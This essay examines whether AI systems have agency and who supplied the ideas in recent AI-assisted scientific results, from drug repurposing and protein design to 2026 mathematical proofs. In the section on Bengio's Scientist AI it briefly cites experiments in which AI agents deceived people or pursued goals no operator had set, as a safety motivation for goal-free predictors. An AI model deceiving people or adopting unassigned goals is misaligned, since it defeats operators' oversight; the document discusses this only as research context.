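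*Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (Butlin, 2023) argues that systems which use a model of their environment to search ahead can reasonably be said to act for reasons. Dung disagrees, because many philosophers think acting for reasons requires more than calculating outcomes. The brain, for example, calculates how to move an arm, but nobody can reflect on that calculation or call it to mind.

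### Agency by degrees

Dung's own proposal is to stop looking for one dividing line. Agency has five dimensions, and a system can score high on some and low on others. Dung says that an unaided chatbot lacks even minimal autonomy and efficacy. The other entries in this table apply Dung's definitions to the two systems in the liver example:

| Dimension | Model answering one prompt | Research agent working for days |
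|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness: seeking certain states in many situations | Minimal: predicting text | Higher: it returns to the question after setbacks |
| Autonomy: starting its own activity and relying on what it has learned | Lacking: it waits for a prompt | Partial: it needs a first instruction, then keeps going |
| Efficacy: affecting the world without someone else's help | Lacking: a person has to act on the text | Some, and more if nobody supervises the robot |
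| Planning: making choices that depend on one another over time | Little beyond the answer itself | Days, if its notes are good |
| Intentionality: acting for reasons it can reflect on | Disputed | Disputed, with more evidence to examine |

Under Dung's rule, one system is more of an agent than another if it scores at least as high on every dimension and higher on some. The research agent is therefore more of an agent than the model that answers once, even if both contain the same language model. To judge whether a model is an agent, we need to know what engineers have connected it to.

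The planning score is open to challenge. In *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) object that people too readily assume agents built on language models can sustain coherent goals, even though these agents inherit the models' errors and unpredictability. This is a reason to check whether an agent keeps its goal over several days, but not to deny that it had a goal at the start.

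Chai and Railton (2026), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, use a similar scheme with seven capacities, including learning from the difference between expected and actual outcomes. They call a sponge larva a low-grade agent because it swims towards light and finds a place to settle, but they don't count AlphaFold as an agent because it only predicts.

### Whether any of this requires consciousness

Dennett's and Butlin's tests do not require consciousness, and neither do Dung's five dimensions. Dung separates agency from consciousness because consciousness is notoriously hard to investigate, and a definition of agency that depended on it would be just as hard to apply. Dung leaves open whether an unconscious system could in fact score the maximum on every dimension.

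Davidson's account is the disputed one. A belief and a desire can cause an action without the person thinking about either, as when a driver brakes for a red light mid-conversation. But some philosophers hold that nothing unconscious could have real beliefs, or that people's reasons are their own only because they can bring them consciously to mind. Dung admits that leaving consciousness out of an account of intentional action is controversial. Someone certain that no language model is conscious can still accept that a research agent pursues goals in the other three senses.

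### Who chooses the question

People set the goals in these examples. Chai and Railton say this is still mostly true of AI agents, which can form sub-goals and plans but not choose their final goals, much as a driverless taxi picks the route but not the destination. They add that natural agents, including people, also revise their final goals.

An assigned goal can still be someone's own. A doctoral student who takes a topic from a supervisor may care about it more than the supervisor does. The student can also come to think that the topic is a waste of time and argue for a different one. People think machines lack this ability. In Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?* (2025), José Penadés, a microbiologist who tested Co-Scientist, calls asking the question "the most valuable thing" and says he does not know whether a machine can ask a very good one.

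Khosrowi separates two kinds of research work. *Execution* means reaching a goal that someone has already set, as when AlphaFold predicts a structure. *Agenda-setting* means deciding which questions, hypotheses and experiments are worth pursuing. Khosrowi has four concerns about systems that help set the agenda.

Forecasts of research trends can steer research, so a forecast that papers will soon link two topics may come true whether or not the link was worth studying. Developers can avoid this by testing a system on old papers, but such a test shows only that the system can predict what people would have done anyway. Once scientists follow its advice, it is hard to tell which discoveries they would otherwise have made. The system might speed up good work or lead to new lines of research, but it might also draw people away from something better.

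Khosrowi also doubts that anyone knows exactly what these systems predict. Scientists may combine two topics because the idea is good, or because a funder likes it or the right people know one another. It is a fallacy to infer that scientists should study something because they probably will, and Khosrowi finds that developers often make this mistake.

The third concern is that a system trained on published work may combine familiar ideas well but miss new ways of thinking about a phenomenon. If a few such systems advise everyone, research may become more uniform.

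If science aims at truths that matter to people, someone has to decide what matters. People could set the values and have the system work within them. Khosrowi replies that researchers often discover their values during the work, as happened when machine learning research raised questions about fairness that nobody had planned for. People in a hurry to publish may also not stop to reflect on their values.

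These are good reasons for caution about handing over the agenda, but they don't depend on a system having aims.

### What curiosity would mean for a machine

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, ask what it would take to build a machine that cared which question it worked on. They want definitions of curiosity, surprise and interest that a computer can calculate and that would apply to both people and machines.

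Some game-playing programs already have a simple version of curiosity. Engineers reward a program for taking actions whose consequences it can't yet predict well, and such programs learn to play many games without using the score. People wrote this reward rule but didn't specify which parts of the game to explore.

For surprise, Krenn and Champion describe two measures. *Surprisal* is −log₂ p, where p is the probability that the observer gave to what happened, so an event with a chance of 1 in 1,024 carries 10 bits. *Bayesian surprise* measures how far an observation changes the observer's beliefs. If an experiment raises the probability of a hypothesis from 50 to 90 per cent, it comes to

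0.9 log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.53 bits.

When a laboratory detector produces pure static, each reading is improbable and so has high surprisal, but none changes what anyone believes. A machine that sought surprisal could watch the static forever, while one that sought Bayesian surprise would turn to something else.

Interest is harder to define. Psychologists describe an interesting thing as new, complex, and something a person feels able to understand, but Krenn and Champion don't know how to calculate the last of these. Even with ratings from their own project, SciMuse, they can't explain what makes an idea interesting. They also wonder whether machines would need something like rivalry or a limited lifespan, since both drive some scientists. They expect people to remain the "strategic leaders" who set the grand directions and allocate resources, even if artificial scientists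 succeed.

### What agents do when they may choose

Research agents already choose their own sub-goals. ARIA's *An AI Scientist Benchmark* (2026) describes a system in which one component proposes several hypotheses and another, the Director, picks the most useful one to test next. The Director can also end the investigation when it judges the theory complete. The component that runs the experiments has instructions not to invent its own plan. Vector Institute's *The AI Scientist* (2026) describes a system that carries out the whole research process, from idea to paper.

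There is less evidence about agents with no assignment. Szeider (2025), in *What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?*, ran six models from four companies three times each, for ten cycles a run. Each agent could store notes and send messages to an operator, who wrote only in reply. The prompt included the line "You have no external task and can do what you want."

In seven of the 18 runs the agent set itself a project. One agent, built on OpenAI's o3, began with ant colonies, which find short routes by laying scent trails that other ants follow, a method programmers have long copied in software. The agent proposed adding a "negative pheromone" to mark bad routes, worked out some of the mathematics, wrote a simulation it could not run, and found four bugs by reading its code. In four other runs the agents experimented on their own thinking, and in the remaining seven they philosophised about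 their own nature.

This is weaker evidence of self-chosen aims than it looks, because the prompt also described the agent as designed for "continuous exploration" and required it to choose what to explore. An agent that started a project was therefore following instructions. Still, the prompt did not mention ants, and the choices followed a pattern by model. All three runs of o3 and all three of GPT-5 produced projects, while all three of Claude Opus 4.1 turned to philosophy. Szeider had set the randomness low, which makes repeated runs more alike, but that can't fully explain the pattern, because Grok 4 behaved in all three ways with randomness at zero.

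Szeider thinks the patterns probably reflect the models' training data and design rather than self-awareness. That may be right, but the aims could still be the models' own, just as people's curiosity is their own even though it comes from evolution and upbringing.

### A scientist with no goals

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, propose a machine called Scientist AI that would do the intellectual work of science without having any goals. They propose it for safety reasons, citing experiments in which AI agents deceived people or pursued goals that no operator had given them. If such a machine is possible, the fact that a model produces hypotheses is not evidence that it has goals.

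Scientist AI would have one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions, weighted by each theory's probability. If theory A has a probability of 0.7 and theory B has a probability of 0.3, and a drug's chance of working is 0.9 under A and 0.2 under B, the answer is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. Bengio and colleagues argue that neither proposing hypotheses nor designing good experiments requires human-like agency.

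*An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), from Bengio's non-profit LawZero, presents a later version. Training teaches the system to treat "someone claimed X" differently from "X is true", so that it explains what people write instead of imitating them. Training also never rewards the system for the effects of its answers. If its forecast of a bank failure makes customers panic, its trainers may penalise it for a wrong forecast but not for the panic.

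*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) defines a predictor Q as *consequence-invariant* if Q = σQ for every σ that shuffles the consequences of its predictions and leaves everything else the same. Such a predictor would give the same answers whatever they led to. A predictor that always gave the same number would also qualify, so the property doesn't make a system useful. LawZero describes its safety case as a mathematical argument that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test those assumptions.

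The usual objection is that a scientist has to decide what to look at next. The forum post *Some thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* argues that actively seeking information is the best way to do science, so a system that can't do it will fall behind those that can. It adds that no one can infer causes from correlations without acting on the world or making assumptions about causes. The point about causes is correct, but people can run the experiments and a predictor can learn from their records, just as a theorist can without entering a laboratory.

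Choosing the next experiment can also be partly mechanical. Suppose two theories are equally likely. If both predict the same result for an experiment, running it won't help decide between them. If the first theory gives a 90 per cent chance of a positive result and the second gives 10 per cent, either result will yield 0.53 bits of Bayesian surprise. A few lines of ordinary code can calculate this figure for every experiment on a list and pick the one with the highest.

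But the code has to specify which question the information is about, and good scientists sometimes change the question. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that what counts as success shifts during an investigation. If a new material does much worse in the laboratory than in simulation, a system with a fixed target may discard it, when it would be better to find out what is wrong with the simulation. Bell Burnell's telescope was for studying quasars, and a program that ranked her charts by what they could reveal about quasars would probably have put the ones with the scruff near the bottom.

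LawZero leaves searching and tool use to separate code, and is now working on extensions that act. The predictor in such a system might have no goals, yet the whole system would pass Dennett's test if it kept seeking information and found ways around obstacles. It would pass Butlin's test only if it had learned from the results how to choose. Chai and Railton write that "Inquiry is a form of agency", which is probably true of the whole cycle of asking, testing and asking again. A single hypothesis, however good, is not evidence of an aim, but it would be much stronger evidence if a system abandoned the question it was given because it had found a better one.

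## Who supplied the ideas in laboratory science

Whatever one thinks about a system's aims, one can ask where the idea in a particular result came from. Somebody or something has to choose the question, propose an answer, pick it out from the alternatives and test it. The table divides up this work for six cases. (Kosmos, from the company Edison Scientific, analyses data sets for scientists, and GPT-6.2 is a general-purpose model from OpenAI.)

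| Case | Who chose the question | Who proposed the answer | Who selected it | Who tested it | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of DNA between bacteria (Co-Scientist) | José Penadés's group, who knew the answer | The group, then the system separately | The group; the system also ranked it first of five | The group, before the system's run | DNA-filled virus heads pick up tails from other viruses |
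| Liver scarring (Co-Scientist) | Gary Peltz's group | The system | The system's ranking, then experts | Peltz's group | Two of three proposed drug classes worked in miniature livers |
| Macular degeneration (Robin) | FutureHouse researchers | The system | The system's tournament | People did the experiments and the system analysed the data | A glaucoma drug is a candidate |
| Data sets from several fields (Kosmos) | Scientists who supplied the data | The system | The system, then people who chose what to publish | The system, with outside scientists checking | About 79% of statements were accurate |
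| Binding proteins (GPT-6.2) | OpenAI | GPT-6.2, with specialised models | Specialised models | Onava, a protein company | 35 of 322 designs bound |
| A machine-learning paper (The AI Scientist) | A workshop's organisers, in broad terms | The system | People, from a batch of papers | The system | The proposed method did not help |

### Heads, tails and an earlier paper

Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A phage's head holds its DNA, and its tail attaches to particular kinds of bacteria. For more than 20 years, Penadés, at Imperial College London, has studied stretches of DNA that sit in bacterial chromosomes and spread by using phage parts. Most of them take both the head and the tail from a phage. One family, the capsid-forming phage-inducible chromosomal islands (cf-PICIs), makes its own heads and needs only a tail. *Chimeric infective particles expand species boundaries in phage-inducible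 chromosomal island mobilization* (He, Patkowski and colleagues, 2025) reports that the group found one of these islands in seven species of bacteria. This was puzzling because a phage's tail usually limits it to one species or even one strain.

The group concluded that the islands release tailless heads full of DNA, which then attach to loose tails from phages that infect other species. The researchers saw the tailless heads under an electron microscope. They then mixed a liquid containing mostly such heads, from *Klebsiella* bacteria, with liquids containing only tails, from *E. coli* phages whose head gene they had disabled. The resulting hybrids carried the island's DNA into different species depending on the tail.

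In an interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What did Google's AI Co-Scientist "Discover"?*, Penadés and his collaborator Tiago Costa explain how this became a test of Co-Scientist. Costa had asked the system how conjugation, the direct transfer of DNA between bacteria, starts. It returned five hypotheses that would take months to check, so Penadés suggested asking it about something they had already solved but had kept secret while they prepared a patent. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) reports that they gave it "minimal background information". Two days later, its top-ranked hypothesis was that cf-PICIs interact with the tails of diverse phages. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* (Gottweis, Penadés and colleagues, 2025) concludes that AI can be a "creative engine" as well as a computational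 tool.

Critics pointed to an earlier paper from the same group, *A widespread family of phage-inducible chromosomal islands only steals bacteriophage tails* (Alqurainy, Miguel-Romero and colleagues, 2023), which had already reported that cf-PICIs take only tails from phages. The writer David Gerard, quoted in ArnoldIT's *Google AI* (2025), said that Google's system had been fed "the Team's Previous Paper with the Answer In It".

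Penadés replies, in effect, that his group knew that paper better than anyone and still missed the answer for years. They assumed any particle leaving a burst cell already had its tail. When the heads failed to infect other bacteria, the group thought the bacteria were the problem and tried one strain after another. Then, while discussing a mutant with a student, Penadés realised that one phage might activate the island and a different one might supply the tail. He thinks Co-Scientist did well because it did not have the group's bias.

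This is a fair answer to Gerard, but Co-Scientist's hypothesis left out the step that the group had found so hard, which was that heads leave the cell without tails and pick them up outside. Penadés says the output gave only the final picture, heads binding to various tails. When the group asked how such particles could form, he called the reply "crap". The system went beyond the 2023 paper by suggesting that the tails come from many different phages and that this explains the islands' wide spread. It also recommended looking at two proteins that, as the group already knew, help determine which tails a head can take.

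Access to the right papers was not enough to produce the hypothesis. The group gave the same prompt to other language models, and none came up with it. Penadés thinks one of them later found the group's results online and still gave the wrong answer.

Another test makes the claim that the system is unbiased look weaker. Penadés asked Co-Scientist why plasmids, small rings of DNA in bacteria, mostly lack the sequences that would let phages carry them. His group's unpublished answer was that plasmids do better by not moving too much. Most of the literature treats plasmids as selfish, and the system's hypotheses followed that view. Penadés called them "pretty cool" but said "they were wrong".

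### Prior presence and selection

The argument over the 2023 paper suggests a test of *prior presence*, which is whether the idea was already in the training text, the papers the system retrieved or the prompt. The answer is often a matter of degree. The idea may appear outright in one paper, its parts may be spread across separate papers, as with Don Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis, or the literature may contain only the concepts needed to express it. Co-Scientist's hypothesis is close to the fish-oil case. Penadés says the system was mostly "connecting the dots" and not thinking of something completely new.

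Keeping the manuscript secret ruled out copying from it, but the people who wrote the prompt knew the answer and could have hinted at it through what they mentioned or left out. Experimenters could guard against this by having someone who does not know the answer write the prompt. They could also rerun the system with the 2023 paper hidden from its searches, though the paper might still have been in the model's training data.

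The test of *selection* is whether people would have picked out the idea without the model. A published idea can go unused for decades because nobody picks it out from among thousands of others. *How to collaborate with AI*, in The Transmitter, describes a neuroscience project in which a language model brought in a mathematical function, the stretched exponential, from other disciplines. People had set the objective, chosen the scoring rule and prepared the data, and they recognised why the result mattered. The article predicts that AI will soon do "things you could have done yourself but, for whatever reason, didn't". Since the function was already in the literature, any credit the model deserves is for selecting it.

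In the gene-transfer case, the group had chosen and tested the idea before giving Co-Scientist the question, so the model contributed nothing to the original discovery. The case is evidence only about what might have happened if the group had asked earlier. Costa guesses that perhaps half of their experiments would then have failed, instead of 90 per cent, saving six months to a year.

That is much less than the comparison between ten years and two days suggests. Penadés was almost ready to publish on the cf-PICIs in 2010, but Richard Novick, who discovered the first island of the wider family, warned him that people would take them for defective phages. Some of the delay therefore came from the need to persuade other scientists. Once Penadés had the right idea, the experiments went quickly.

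Another of Co-Scientist's hypotheses, that the islands might also spread by conjugation, may be better evidence of a contribution. Neither Penadés nor Costa, who is an expert on conjugation, had considered this. They wrote to Eduardo Rocha at the Pasteur Institute, who studies both conjugation and phage satellites, and he had not thought of it either. The group began testing the idea. If it proves correct, Co-Scientist will have produced a hypothesis that all three specialists had overlooked.

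### New uses for old drugs

Gary Peltz, a professor at Stanford, compared Co-Scientist's choices of drug target with his own in a study of liver fibrosis, the scarring that accompanies chronic liver disease. According to Dolan (2025), in *Google's AI co-scientist just solved a biological mystery*, Peltz wrote a single careful prompt. In it, he told the system to look for chemical changes that affect gene activity without altering the DNA sequence, and he specified the laboratory method he would use. Co-Scientist proposed three classes of drug target. Peltz added two targets that had more support in the literature.

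Peltz's group tested drugs against all five targets, three proposed by the system and two by Peltz, in organoids, which are miniature livers grown from stem cells. Drugs against two of the system's targets reduced scarring, but drugs against Peltz's two did not.

The comparison is fairer than most, but five targets are too few to show that the system chooses better than an expert. If two of the five targets work and someone picks three at random, both successes will be among the three with probability

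C(3,2)/C(5,2) = 3/10.

Peltz also chose his targets by the amount of published support, whereas a scientist looking for something new might deliberately avoid the best-supported options.

One of the effective drugs was vorinostat, which US regulators have approved for cancer. Peltz found more than 180,000 papers on liver fibrosis in PubMed, a database of medical research. Seven of them mentioned vorinostat, and only two had directly investigated it as a treatment for fibrosis. The idea was therefore already in print, but a specialist would probably not have selected it. Peltz was writing a grant application on the subject at the time, and the suggestion surprised him.

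Robin's best-known result is also a new use for an existing drug. *Robin* (Ghareeb and Chang, 2025) describes the system's search for a treatment for dry age-related macular degeneration, a major cause of blindness. Robin suggested helping the cells behind the retina clear away debris and identified ripasudil, a glaucoma drug, as a way to do this. Experiments on cultured cells supported the suggestion. Ghareeb and Chang say nobody had proposed ripasudil for this disease before.

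If they are right, that exact pairing of drug and disease was absent from the literature. But ripasudil belongs to a well-known class of drugs, the rho kinase inhibitors, and earlier work may still have connected other drugs in the class with the retina. It is harder to say whether eye specialists would have picked ripasudil. One could find out by asking them to choose drugs for the same purpose and testing those drugs in the same experiments, as Peltz did with his two targets.

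Ghareeb and Chang call Robin "semi-autonomous" but also credit it with "fully automating the key intellectual steps" of science. Both descriptions can be true only if choosing the disease, which people did, is not a key intellectual step.

*Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and Robin on the same day in May 2026. Ars Technica's *Two AI-based science assistants succeed with drug-retargeting tasks* (2026) called the systems' hypotheses "largely straightforward", since they mostly proposed that a certain drug would work for a certain disease. That description is reasonable, but such hypotheses can still be useful. A computer could list every pairing of an approved drug with a disease in seconds, and most would be useless. The skill is in choosing a few worth testing, so a system's success rate matters more than the originality of each pairing.

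### How often Kosmos is right

Scientists give Kosmos a data set and a broad objective, and it spends hours analysing the data, searching the literature and forming hypotheses before writing a report. When the Kosmos team tested the system's reliability, independent scientists judged 79.4 per cent of a sample of its statements accurate, according to *Kosmos* (2025). The checkers had to do their own analysis of each claim about data and mark it supported, refuted or unsure. They could mark a claim about the literature supported even if the evidence for some parts was inconclusive, so the figure may be slightly too high.

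Accuracy also varied widely by kind of statement. Claims that reported an analysis or summarised the literature were accurate more often than average, but those that combined findings into an interpretation, the kind most like new ideas, were accurate only about 58 per cent of the time.

Even an average accuracy of 79.4 per cent is less reassuring than it sounds when a conclusion depends on several statements. If it depends on five, and each independently has that chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.794⁵, or about 32 per cent. Errors in a real report will often be connected, which changes the figure, but someone still has to check every statement the conclusion depends on.

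The team presents seven discoveries from Kosmos. Three of them reproduce findings from manuscripts that Kosmos did not open during its runs. This is similar to the gene-transfer test, except that some of these manuscripts were already online as preprints, so the language models inside Kosmos might have encountered them in training.

A statement can also be accurate but not worth making. Ai2, a non-profit AI institute, reports a discussion in which the researcher Majumder called the ability to tell interesting results from trivial ones "scientific taste" and said today's systems do not reliably have it. People chose which seven discoveries to present from Kosmos's output, so the published list reflects their taste as well as the system's abilities.

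### Proteins from a general-purpose model

With a designed protein, the new object is easier to separate from the idea behind it. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* presented small proteins meant to bind to five targets. OpenAI's researchers set the task, and GPT-6.2 designed the three-dimensional shapes by reasoning and writing code. Specialised biology models then supplied the amino-acid sequences and chose which candidates to test. Onava made 322 of them and found that 35 (10.9 per cent) bound to their targets.

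oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports that 18 of the 35 successes were for one target, the inflammatory protein IL-17A, and only one was for another, TrkA. Binding is also an early step in developing a drug. A useful drug has to be stable, safe and specific to its target, and these experiments did not test for those properties.

凤凰网's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026) notes that the original paper on RFdiffusion, a program built for protein design, reported a success rate of 19 per cent. The comparison is only rough because the two sets of targets were different. On a computer benchmark for designing proteins around a given structural feature, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded 43.7 per cent of the time and RFdiffusion 27.8 per cent, while GPT-6.2 did slightly worse than RFdiffusion.

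In another experiment, OpenAI's models redesigned the loops that small antibodies use to grip their target. Of the 182 new sequences, 128 (about 70 per cent) bound to the target. This was probably an easier task, because the models started from an antibody that already worked.

The sequences of these proteins may well be new, but the idea of making a small protein that binds to one of these targets is old, and OpenAI supplied it in the task. Researchers can check whether a sequence is new by comparing it with the known ones in a database, which is much simpler than finding out whether anyone has ever thought of a hypothesis. OpenAI acknowledges that memorised training data may have affected some of its computer benchmarks.

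No person would have drawn these particular shapes unaided, but a specialised program might have produced others that bound just as well. How redundant GPT-6.2 was, in Clark and Khosrowi's sense, therefore depends on what other software could have produced. The specialised models selected the individual designs for testing, with neither people nor GPT-6.2 making that choice.

### Rating ideas before and after the work

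Unlike these cases, a controlled study in 2024 compared a model's ideas with people's under the same conditions. Chenglei Si and colleagues at Stanford recruited more than 100 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with text, to write ideas or to review ideas without knowing their source. The team's system used a language model to generate 4,000 rough ideas per topic, then removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty, against 4.84 for the human ideas. They rated the model's ideas slightly lower for feasibility.

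The obvious weakness was that nobody had tried the ideas out. Si and colleagues (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, therefore randomly assigned ideas from the two sources to 43 expert researchers. Each expert spent more than 100 hours carrying out the assigned project and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers, again without knowing where the ideas had come from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed between the idea and the finished project:

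| Measure | Model's ideas | Human ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Scores for the model's ideas fell significantly more than scores for people's ideas on all four measures. On expected effectiveness, the model's ideas started well ahead, at 6.00 against 4.83, and finished behind, at 4.13 against 4.78. The final difference was too small to be statistically reliable, so the experiment shows that the model's advantage disappeared but is only weak evidence that people's ideas were better. Si and colleagues ruled out the explanation that the experts had changed the model's ideas more while carrying them out.

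Part of the fall may come from how the system chose its ideas. Suppose that the apparent quality of an idea, *s*, is its real quality, *q*, plus an error, *e*, and that both vary independently in a bell curve around an average of zero. Then the expected real quality of an idea that looks as good as *s* is

E[q | s] = s × σ_q² / (σ_q² + σ_e²),

where σ_q² and σ_e² measure how widely real quality and error vary. If they vary equally, an idea that looks three points better than average is really only 1.5 points better, on average. A tournament that picks a few ideas out of thousands will favour those with large errors in their favour. The scores then fall when experiments replace impressions, provided that the ranking program and the human reviewers were impressed by some of the same things. The human authors had far fewer ideas to choose from, so there was less room for this effect.

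This is a problem for any system that ranks its own hypotheses. Gottweis and colleagues found that the ratings of Co-Scientist's ideas rose as it used more computing, with no sign of levelling off. But the ratings came from its own tournament, so a longer search could be finding better ideas, more persuasive ones, or both. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites evidence that language models reviewing papers focus on technical validity and pay less attention to novelty than expert reviewers do. A tournament judged by a language model may have the same fault.

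Experts' opinions of Co-Scientist were less impressive. They ranked its output against that of three ordinary language models on 11 research problems, from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random rankings would average about 2.5, and with only 11 problems a difference of 0.14 could easily be chance. The experts also gave it the highest scores for novelty (3.64 out of 5) and impact (3.09).

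These comparisons used models from 2024 and early 2025, which are far weaker than those of late 2026. Newer models may well have better ideas, and the gap that Si and colleagues found could now be smaller or favour the model. Even with better models, ideas will still need to be carried out before they are judged. *Measuring the Gap* instead compares the overall spread of models' ideas with the spread of ideas in published papers. This could reveal whether models keep returning to the same few topics, which ratings of single ideas cannot.

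Some systems now test their own ideas, at least in machine learning, where an experiment mostly consists of running code. Scientific American's *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready* discusses a paper produced this way. Developers at the Tokyo company Sakana AI submitted three papers by their system, The AI Scientist, to a 2025 workshop on disappointing results in deep learning, and one scored high enough for acceptance. In that paper, the system proposed a way of training neural networks, tested it and reported that it did not help. People had picked the three papers from a larger batch.

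## Who supplied the ideas in the mathematical results of 2026

The credit for a laboratory finding is in doubt as long as the finding itself is. Mathematics mostly avoids this problem because a computer can check every step of a proof written in the language Lean, though people still have to check that the Lean statement is the one mathematicians had in mind. The remaining question is who did what. Between September and December 2026, AI systems helped to settle four famous problems, and people steered them to very different degrees.

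### Alpöge, Claude and the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, concerns the zeta function, which equals 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + … when s is greater than 1 and extends to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that all the function's zeros, apart from some well-understood ones, have real part ½. If this is true, a standard estimate of the number of primes below x is off by not much more than √x. For example, there are about 37.6 billion primes below a trillion, and the square root of a trillion is a million.

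On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof he had found with Claude. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his account of their contributions. Alpöge set out to combine two ideas from a simpler setting, one of them new, and guided the work to the right setting for the full problem. He writes that from then on Claude left him "in awe" and "far outpaced me near the finish line".

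His main example involves a method that Sergei Stepanov used to prove a version of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. The method relies on the fact that if a nonzero polynomial of degree d vanishes m times over at each of N points, then N × m is at most d. For a given degree, a higher multiplicity m therefore puts a tighter limit on the number of points. For example, a polynomial of degree 1,000 that vanishes ten times over at every point of interest allows at most 100 such points.

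Mathematicians test for multiplicity by differentiating, but there is no obvious way to differentiate whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. Each lift partly substitutes for multiplicity. For a sum over the numbers up to X, Claude suggested a chain of √X lifts, or a thousand lifts when X is a million. Alpöge expects this suggestion to make mathematicians "fall out of their chairs" and says there were tens of such moments.

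By Alpöge's account, he supplied the plan and Claude supplied many of the steps that made it work. It is less clear who had the idea of chaining the lifts, because Alpöge writes that the simpler setting "led us" to it. His timeline begins with OpenAI's 6 October announcement about a "Stepanov determinant", so the plan probably drew partly on a rival company's work.

Alpöge had reasons both to overstate and to understate Claude's contribution. He works for the company that makes Claude, which had gone public the day before, but a mathematician gains little personally by saying that a program outpaced him.

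An earlier attempt offers a rough comparison. Anthropic describes asking an unreleased version of Claude to take "a real stab" at the hypothesis. The model failed, but it raised the proven minimum share of zeros that obey the hypothesis from 41.6 to 67.2 per cent. Alpöge's guidance may explain the different result in November, but Anthropic may also have had a better model by then, and OpenAI had made its announcement in the meantime.

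Nobody fully understood the proof when it appeared. The Associated Press's *Anthropic worker claims to have solved a Holy Grail of math problems* (2026) reports that Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and that his work with AI had produced more than 250,000 pages, but that he had not yet "mastered a massive neighbourhood around its mathematics". The mathematician Alex Kontorovich said that he did not understand the proof yet either and would have to do the work. If a discoverer must be able to explain the whole result, no person had discovered this proof when it was announced.

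### 3-SAT and invariant subspaces

In a 3-SAT problem, the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for n variables meets a list of conditions, each involving up to three of them, such as "x is true or y is false or z is true". Trying every choice takes about 2ⁿ steps. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was that, for some fixed number δ above zero, every algorithm would need at least 2^(δn) steps on the hardest problems. A refutation has to beat 2^(δn) for every δ above zero. An algorithm that takes 2^(n/100) steps is not enough, since δ could be smaller than 1/100.

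OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis on 26 October. Anthropic posted its own in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026) and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. If that date is right, the model cannot have learned the answer from OpenAI's announcement, and neither company's system was indispensable, since the other had a refutation too.

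The claim of "no human input" covers only how the model found the core algorithm. People presumably chose to work on 3-SAT, and a model can learn from decades of research on the problem during training. The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reports in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (October 2026) that researchers posted simpler proofs within days.

The fourth result is about operations that leave part of a space in place. If you rotate a ball, most lines through its centre move, but the axis of rotation stays where it is. The invariant subspace problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space likewise maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the whole space and the zero vector alone. Such a space has lengths and angles, and infinitely many independent directions.

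On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper that answers no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. An internal model found the argument, and Anthropic's researchers confirmed it and improved the presentation. The paper bears Claude's signature, which shows how Anthropic wants to assign the credit but isn't evidence of how much people contributed. The paper's length is more informative, because a specialist can read five pages and judge where the idea lies, which nobody can yet do with 17 million lines of Lean.

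### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. For a fluid of constant density, they are

∂u/∂t + (u·∇)u = νΔu − ∇p + f, with ∇·u = 0,

where u is the fluid's velocity, p its pressure, ν its viscosity and f any outside force, such as a propeller. Setting ν to zero gives the Euler equations, for a fluid without friction. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a flow that starts smoothly can "blow up", with its speed growing without limit in a finite time. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for a proof of any one of four statements. Statements A and B say that a fluid with no outside force always stays smooth. Statements C and D say that some flow breaks down even though the force on it is smooth.

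OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof of statements C and D of the official problem description on 8 September. In the proof, a smooth force acts on a fluid at rest and produces a vortex that spirals inwards, stretches and speeds up without limit, while its total energy stays finite. The proof leaves open whether a fluid can do this without an outside force.

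OpenAI describes the work roughly as follows:

1. On 1 September, staff heard rumours that two Millennium Prize problems had fallen. They set groups of agents to work on all the open ones, and gave different versions of Navier–Stokes to separate groups.
2. They also set easier problems. Nearly 100 agents spent about 50 hours on the Euler equations and found a blowup with no outside force.
3. Staff then judged Navier–Stokes the most promising problem. They moved agents to it from the other problems and put the Euler solution in their prompts.
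4. They encouraged the groups to try different approaches. After a while they used Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, to collect each group's most useful insights and pass them to the others.
5. A group of about 10,000 agents reached the proof on 5 September, about 88 hours after the first agents started. GPT-6 Astra put it into Lean in another 17 hours.

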